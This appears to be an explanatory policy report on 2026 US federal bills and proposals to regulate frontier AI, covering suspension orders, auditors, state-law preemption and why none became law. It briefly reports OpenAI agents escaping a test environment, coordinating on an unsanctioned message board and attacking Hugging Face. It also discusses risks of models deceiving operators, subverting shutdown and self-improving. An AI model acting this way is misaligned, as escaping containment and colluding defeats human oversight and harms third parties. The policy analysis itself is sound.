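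Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly acted with them, but usually not an unrelated person running a downloaded copy.

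The bill would make this Commerce Department procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. To do so again on this ground, it would have to use the procedure, with its deadlines, notices to Congress and eventual judicial review. This limit on officials would protect companies from improvised orders. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that it could also slow the response to an attack, because the bill does not explain how Commerce would work with the FBI, the military and the cybersecurity agency.

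### The state laws it would displace

H.R. 9925 would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

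The summary plainly treats existing state laws as targets, but the word "new" could let a state argue that a law already in force is not covered. The clause on incident reporting, by contrast, may be too broad, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without clearly limiting them to catastrophic ones. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warned that drafting problems could extend the preemption to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

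ARI also objected that the preemption would take effect at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the under secretary would have 180 days, until the end of June, to write the rules. Licensing the first auditor with room for a client might take three more months, until the end of September. The largest developers would then have a year to hire an auditor, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until March 2029. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so the wait could be longer.

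States would lose their audit requirements for that whole period, although some federal duties would start sooner. Developers would have to provide model reports from the day of enactment, and large developers would also need frameworks and yearly audits after a year. The sponsors could address ARI's objection by not preempting each kind of state law until the matching federal rule was working.

The preemption would also last indefinitely, unlike the three-year version in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill does not tie the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the disclosure rules, perhaps as compelled speech, the states might still be barred from replacing them.

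### Criticism and the sponsors' replies

ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited the sponsors with improving the draft and giving the government a way to halt deployment. But he objected that developers would still weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks and decide whether to release it, despite having a strong incentive to sell it. His objection is partly true even for the largest companies. A licensed auditor would weigh the same risks and report to the government, but the auditor's view would not bind the company. Developers in the lower tiers would not be subject to this review.

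ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposed that the government conduct the first audits itself, because no independent private market yet existed, and hand the work over gradually as one developed. This would avoid the wait for licensed firms and auditors' dependence on their clients' fees, but it would require money and experts that the new office would lack.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's position. The bill never mentions CAISI, authorizes no money, and gives the office no special power to hire or pay experts. Its only fees would cover the cost of registration. Yet the office would have 180 days to finish its main regulations and open a channel for incident reports, and it would first need an under secretary and staff. These gaps may be the bill's most serious practical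 weakness, because every licensed auditor depends on the office's approval. The sponsors had written a solution in June and could restore it.

The office would also have trouble investigating incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the office could not issue subpoenas or demand documents about an incident. It could obtain a licensed auditor's full report and supporting material, but companies in the middle tier would have no licensed auditor. Whistleblowers might provide some of the missing information. The June draft would have protected them, but H.R. 9925 would let employees report an incident confidentially without giving them any new protection against being fired for it.

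Other critics thought the sponsors asked too much of developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. The objection has some merit for companies that already pay outside testers, because much of the required work would overlap. The largest would need a yearly audit, two or more licensed assessments a year, and a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

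The July bill addressed part of the complaint by requiring licensed auditors only for much larger companies. It would also let developers impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditors, which would reduce the risk of leaks. But it added suspension orders, a new and much stronger federal power over the same companies that gained lighter audits.

Obernolte defended the bill, saying it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". He also said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". His announcement presented a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

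Those replies are more convincing about the cost to industry than about the bill's gaps. A company with less than $50 million in revenue would only have to file model and incident reports, a modest burden for anyone able to train a frontier model. But the rules would not be very clear until the under secretary defined an adequate audit, a substantial change to a model and the minimum contents of a framework. A national standard also does not have to be permanent or take effect before the federal audits begin.

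### Subramanyam's containment proposal and the bill's progress

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted it to directly address the failure that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment. At an event on August 24, he said that the bill assumed developers would contain their models and that he hoped to add explicit containment guidelines, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He was still asking for advice on how to make containment more than voluntary. He wanted a markup in September and hoped Congress would make progress on the problem by the end of the year.

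The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks to explain how a developer keeps outsiders from stealing its model weights, but it does not list keeping a model from reaching outside systems as a topic they must cover. An auditor might cover containment as part of managing catastrophic risk, but only at a very large developer. Every developer would have to report a loss of control, though only after containment had failed.

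Congress could write detailed technical rules into the statute, such as a ban on internet access during certain tests. These rules would be easy to enforce but could become outdated quickly, and some tests need a network connection. The sponsors could instead require every framework to include containment and let the under secretary set and update the details. To cover all frontier developers, they would also have to extend the framework requirement to the lowest tier.

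Ian Reynolds, who manages AI public policy at Hugging Face, also called for better standardized disclosure. The bill would set a common channel and deadline for reports, but it specifies only a few facts that each report must include and leaves the rest to later regulation.

The September markup is not known to have taken place. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the July 23 referral. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. IAPP thought the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress that month.

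As of early December 2026, H.R. 9925 had no known committee or floor vote, and Subramanyam's containment language was not known to have been added to the bill.

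## Stronger and weaker proposals in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic proposed different federal controls on frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and require prior federal approval for other advanced models. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had cosponsored a voluntary bill in February, now wanted mandatory standards. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal court. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

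Events from July to September had changed the debate. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis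 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Washington as intransigent despite the industry's increasingly urgent warnings.

Some of the proposals that followed were bills, while others were drafts or lists of principles.

| Proposal | Form | Who would check models | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, September 23 | Bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department withholds its approval |
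| Warner, September 29 | Bill | A safety board in the Commerce Department | No such power reported |
| Cantwell, October 7 | Principles | Government experts and independent auditors | No release without a passing audit, but enforcement undecided |
| Anthropic, leaked October 16 | Draft text | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court orders it at Commerce's request |
| Amodei, November | Outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | The government blocks risky training |
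| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Unpublished draft | In dispute as of September | The government blocks a release, and the company can go to court |

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. MeriTalk dated the introduction September 3, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, shows that the sponsors only announced the bill that day.

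The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A developer would also have to submit its plans before starting work on a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By contrast, S. 5616, the 2024 bill for a safety review office, would have allowed developers to train a model without permission and release it unless an official objected.

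"Advanced" AI would mean systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The threshold is ten times higher in S. 5616, the 2025 bill on Energy Department testing (S. 2938), and the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill on licensed auditors. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore fall under the pause but outside those three bills.

The conditions for ending the pause do not include a date. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate confirm its leaders, and the department recruit experts, many of them from the paused industry. S. 5616 gave a much smaller office a year from enactment to write its rules. Vacancies would prolong the pause, so a president who opposed the restrictions could not end it by leaving posts unfilled. Similarly, the temporary pause could become indefinite if Congress failed to fund the department.

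The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Stan reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. S. 2938, by contrast, would apply its definition only to a system that can also work autonomously for long stretches and may be able to modify itself to escape control.

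*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold. It included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It did not specify whether the comparison was with an ordinary person or with the best expert in each field. The choice matters because a model could outperform most people at most mental tasks long before it outperformed every specialist. The text of a ban backed by prison terms should specify which comparison applies.

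Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is the hardest to apply, because a chatbot that can bluff in a card game can already deceive people. Read literally, the ban could cover many products now in use. The sponsors seem to have had a narrower aim, since the summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

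A person who violated the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in S. 5616. The sponsors compared this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (the summary's term), which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Dissolution could deter even a rich developer that would treat a fine as a business expense.

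Sanders based the case for the bill on the industry's own statements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a post in which Sanders argued that if company leaders acknowledged they were losing control of a dangerous technology, it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. This is a better argument for the pause than for the permanent ban. A developer might learn to control a superintelligent system and prove it, but the bill would still forbid that system unless Congress changed the law. Supporters could reply that a mistake about control might be irreversible, so Congress should have to vote before anyone takes the risk.

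*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, thought the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

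Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department toward such agreements, and the summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies. But the domestic pause would start before any other country had agreed to anything. President Trump said that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he was right, a pause of a few months might shorten that lead only a little, but the sponsors could not promise such a short pause.

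### Warner's AI Safety Board and a voluntary bill

On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

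A developer planning to release a model on December 15 would have to give the board access by October 31. This 45-day period compares with 30 days in President Trump's voluntary review, and the developer could not opt out. But the reported terms do not include a power to refuse a release after a bad test. If the board found a danger, it would presumably have to show that the developer had broken one of its standards. This would be easier if the board had written demanding standards in advance than if the danger was new.

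Warner called the request "as pared down as possible". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. He thought it would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department.

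A House bill introduced on September 3 would do much less. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would direct NIST to publish standards and guidelines on how organizations can deploy AI agents safely. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary, so they might help a careful company, but any company could ignore them without penalty.

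### Cantwell's framework

On October 7 Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for frontier AI. Her central demand is that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets federal safety standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

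NIST would develop the standards with other agencies and update them regularly. The standards would have to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; AI systems that improve themselves; and agents that escape from secure test environments, the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. Systems with dangerous capabilities would receive closer review, and open-source models would have specialized standards.

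Government and independent experts would test models continuously. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better placed to find out whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report incidents, such as a model unsafely improving itself or building other models without being told to.

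These principles go far beyond S. 3952, the bill Cantwell had cosponsored in February to put NIST's AI center into law. Under that bill, a developer could refuse a test and still release its model. Cantwell's framework would make NIST's standards binding from the start and require developers to submit to testing and pass an audit before release. In 2024 Cruz had objected that NIST's voluntary guidance could become the basis for binding rules.

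Cantwell's framework would also give auditors more influence than the FRONTIER Act would. The House bill would let a developer release a model despite a bad audit unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, while Cantwell's framework would hold back any model that lacked a passing audit. If developers could choose and pay their auditors, they would therefore have a much stronger reason to look for lenient ones, so Congress would need strict rules on who performs the audits and who pays for them.

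The framework's largest gap is enforcement. The aide said that the committee's Democrats would work out the mechanism as they turned the framework into legislation and brought in partners, and that it could include civil or criminal penalties depending on the violation. It is also undecided which agency would enforce the standards. Congress could protect NIST's voluntary work with companies by having NIST write the standards and another part of the Commerce Department enforce them, roughly as S. 5616 divided the work.

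The principles may lead to more than one bill. Democrats won the Senate in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again from January 2027. Her framework is now a better guide to the committee's next agenda than when she released it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill among a small number of congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson described the draft as the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had been promoting since June. The company defends the proposals as "sensible policies" in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models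 blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The June framework had seemed tougher. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had also wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Critics of the October draft argued that it did not fulfill these promises.

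Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify their own qualifications, and the department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The ban on payments tied to results would not solve this problem, since a developer could pay a flat fee and hire a more agreeable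 evaluator next time. The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same weakness, because its auditors could lose their licenses for missing a serious danger, a greater risk than evaluators would face under Anthropic's draft.

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, which mirror those in California law. But the draft omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act also covers, so its list could exclude a model that explained how to make a nerve agent capable of killing thousands of people.

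### The court order and "without deference"

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model that met those conditions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model.

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. When a company challenges an ordinary agency decision, the judge usually gives some weight to the agency's factual findings, especially on technical subjects, and may uphold a decision he or she would not have made if the agency had enough evidence and reasoned sensibly. Under the draft, the judge would instead decide from scratch whether the model was dangerous. The court would treat the department's conclusion that a model could help someone make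 a pathogen as one side's argument, and would not be bound by a favorable report from an evaluator either.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without first going to court, and a judge might not review the order for about six weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to go to court first, and the developer could keep the model available until the judge ruled, unless the court issued a temporary order. If the department was right about the danger, the public would be exposed to it in the meantime.

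Before blocking a model, the judge would also have to consider the order's harm to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The department would already have had to show an imminent risk of catastrophe, which makes the omission less one-sided than it sounds, but a judge could still read the clause as permission to refuse an order after finding that the risk was real. Requiring the court to weigh both kinds of harm would prevent that reading.

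Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also displace state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. Because the department could not define what counts as a safe model, Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules needed strengthening. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization concerned with AI evaluation, argued that a federal law that displaces state safety rules should at least create a system that can "evolve in time".

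Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on companies' security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had been trying to add containment to the FRONTIER Act since August. Lawmakers could take those provisions from the draft without accepting its rules on courts and evaluators.

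### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply at length. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to write them into legislation.

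Cimino promised changes on preemption. Anthropic still believed that Congress should override state safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard, but the company would make clearer that states could regulate evaluators and a company's ability to shut down its models. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic called the original wording "not precise enough".

Cimino conceded less about the court order. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He added that the draft would not replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls. If that was the intention, the clause barring other officials from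 suspending a model needed an explicit exception.

Cimino defended the damage thresholds by saying they came directly from California law, but thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He did not disavow the draft as a whole.

Anthropic had some reason to worry about abuse. The Trump administration had forced it to suspend access to a model earlier in the year, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Hashim saw the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. A court that owed the government no deference would give a company real protection against an official who used safety as a pretext to punish it.

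Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but rejected the comparison with workplace safety. He argued that an ordinary hazard does limited damage while a court considers it, but a mistake about frontier AI might be permanent. He pointed out that even the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down immediately and then defend the decision quickly in court.

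Suspending first and holding a hearing afterward is safer if the law sets a short deadline for the court to act. A three-day suspension followed by a hearing before an independent judge would give the government time to prevent a disaster, and a baseless order would affect the company for days instead of weeks. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the House's FRONTIER Act does this. The draft has a judge review the case before any suspension, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary who issued the order decide the first appeal.

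### Amodei's November outline

In November, Amodei proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

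The October draft dealt with blocking a model's release or use, whereas the November outline would let the government intervene during training. Earlier intervention matters because a model can cause harm before its developer sells it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Evaluators working inside a company could also notice problems that periodic visits would miss. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had recommended much the same arrangement to a Senate subcommittee in September.

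The waiting period targeted AI that speeds up its own development. If a company finished a much stronger model on March 1, it could not use the model to help build a successor until some time between April 30 and May 30. Testers would have those weeks to look for signs that the model might sabotage the work or pass on unwanted goals. Amodei would delay only one use of one model, while Sanders and Casar would stop advanced development everywhere until a new department was ready. To enforce the delay, the government would need to know what a company was doing with its models internally, and Congress would have to define "much stronger".

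David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies could afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but the waiting period would mainly affect whichever company had just built a much stronger model. It would therefore slow the leaders more than the firms trying to catch them. The charge applies better to the October draft, which would have displaced state laws and let the largest developers choose their own evaluators.

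The November outline would correct some of the draft's weaknesses, but it was not legislative text. A bill based on it would still have to specify who could serve as an evaluator and whether an official or a judge would decide to block a training run.

### The bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

The Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, was negotiating a separate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered it the bill most likely to lead to action in 2026, because Thune controlled the Senate floor and Cruz controlled the committee. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and none is known to have appeared by early December.

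Most of what is known about the bill comes from Reuters' interviews with two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to their accounts, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

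This would be a large change for Thune. His 2023 bill with Klobuchar, S. 3312, let companies certify their own compliance and barred the Secretary of Commerce from using a risk report to block a release. In September 2026 he still wanted a "light touch", but he told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He also worried about the race with China and thought some people were dwelling on worst cases.

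The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wanted to limit the power of the Commerce Department and spoke of a role for "independent judges". The phrase could mean federal judges, as in Anthropic's draft, or neutral experts who would assess a model's safety. If it meant federal judges, the government could still run the tests but would need a court's agreement to act on the results. If it meant neutral experts, private evaluators might replace government testers, and the bill would need rules on their competence and pay.

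Cruz had nevertheless moved a long way since 2024, when he fought even a voluntary AI Safety Institute. He now said he shared the safety concerns and was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He also insisted that a federal standard address the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. The risks he listed on X did not include loss of control or cyberattacks, the dangers that the July attack had made most visible.

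Gold and Wu (2026) reported in mid-September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. OpenAI's support does not show how strict the bill would have been, because the senators had not yet agreed on the power to block a model.

Cruz had canceled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, but in September he said the committee might hold one. On September 14 Thune said he hoped to reintroduce the bill "soon", and two weeks later Cruz told the Senate that the work was continuing. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations among the three senators.

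## Why none of the bills has become law

Congress enacts few of the bills its members introduce, so the failure of any one AI safety bill is unsurprising. But committees approved four of these bills, and it is less clear why nobody who controlled the House or Senate floor advanced any of them. Several explanations account for some of the failures. The dispute over state laws explains much of the difficulty in 2026, but it came too late to explain the failures of 2024. Industry opposition poorly explains the failure of the voluntary bills, since the largest AI companies asked Congress in writing to pass them.

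### The usual odds

Members of the 2021–2022 Congress introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions, of which 362 (about 2.4 percent) became public laws, according to figures in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). The rate was also 2.4 percent in the previous Congress and 3.9 percent in the one before. These rates somewhat understate a proposal's chances because members often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and a package that combines a dozen bills counts as a single law.

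Congress has become less productive. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 enacted 274 public laws, according to the Congressional Record's *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), fewer than any Congress in Brookings' table, which begins in 1947. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributed much of the low output to split party control and also cited infighting among House Republicans. The current Congress had enacted 138 laws by November 3, 2026, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws*. None of this year's laws mentions an AI safety office in its title.

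A bill's chances improve greatly once it gets past committee. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) traced the Senate bills that either won committee approval or went to the floor without it, about 550 in each Congress.

| What happened to the bill | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law on its own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law as part of another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
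| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

The middle column is probably the best guide to 2023 and 2024, because the parties also split control of Congress in those years. It gives a bill about a 31 percent chance of becoming law in some form. Committees approved three of the AI bills in 2024: S. 3312, on certification, and the two bills to codify the AI Safety Institute, S. 4178 and H.R. 9497. If each had an independent 31 percent chance, all three would fail about a third of the time (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33). A joint failure was even more likely than that, because the two codification bills had the same purpose and much the same opponents, so their chances were not really independent. Adding H.R. 9363, the codification bill that the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026, lowers the chance that all the bills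 fail only to about 23 percent, and that bill could still pass before January 3.

The other bills never received a committee vote, and their odds of becoming law were far worse. S. 5616, the AI Safety Review Office bill, was introduced two weeks before its Congress ended, and bills introduced that late almost never become law.

Unanimous committee support also helps a bill less than it once did. Volden and Wiseman (2025) found in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* that House committee chairs averaged only about one law each in 2023 and 2024, the lowest figure in their data, which begin in 1973. They trace the decline to changes in the 1990s that moved power from committees to party leaders. This helps explain why H.R. 9363 did not reach the floor despite 29 committee votes in favor, including the chair's.

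The same study weakens two other explanations, that Congress won't pass anything about AI and that the 2024 bills simply ran out of time. Senator Joni Ernst got much of the AI ACCORD Act into another law, and Senator Gary Peters got much of a bill on the origins of digital content into the defense act for fiscal 2024. The defense act that left out the codification bills became Public Law 118-159, and 115 more laws from that Congress carry later numbers, so Congress was still finishing a great deal of business in its last weeks when its leaders left these bills out.

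### The dispute over state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Nearly every senator was unwilling to displace state laws without replacing them with federal rules. The vote left open whether senators would accept preemption in exchange for a federal safety standard, and most of the later dispute has been about the terms of that exchange.

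The administration kept pressing for preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, reports that in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light federal law that would displace existing and future state ones.

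Meanwhile, states passed more AI laws that a federal law could displace. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both require developers of frontier models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring outside evaluations. None of these laws existed when the Senate committee approved S. 4178 in July 2024, so a federal disclosure rule would have been a clear gain for safety groups then. By mid-2026, the same rule could have left those groups worse off if it displaced the state laws.

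Democrats were divided over this trade. Lori Trahan accepted preemption in both the June draft of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, and Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a Senate bill that would include it. But other House Democrats objected to the June draft mainly because of preemption. Republican leaders needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, so a split among Democrats could stop a bill even if every Republican supported it.

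Preemption is therefore a good explanation for why the Great American AI Act has not become law, and part of the reason the FRONTIER Act and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks moved slowly. It does not explain why the 2024 codification bills failed, since Cruz opposed them for other reasons. It also does not directly explain why S. 2938, the Energy Department testing bill, and H.R. 9363 have stalled, since neither depends on displacing state laws. Leaders who want preemption might have held H.R. 9363 back as a popular addition to a larger deal. The June draft combined preemption with the subject of H.R. 9363, but no public evidence shows that leaders delayed the separate bill for that reason.

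### White House opposition to compulsory oversight

The Trump administration has consistently opposed burdensome AI regulation, but it came close to supporting a compulsory review of AI models in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly explored a government review of such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

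Although the administration had refused to require a review of every frontier model, it was still willing to restrict particular ones. On June 12 it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not U.S. citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would set procedures and deadlines that limit the administration's freedom to impose such restrictions, which gives the White House a reason to resist even a law that increases federal power.

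*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", but this criticism does not mean that 60 senators would vote for a different policy.

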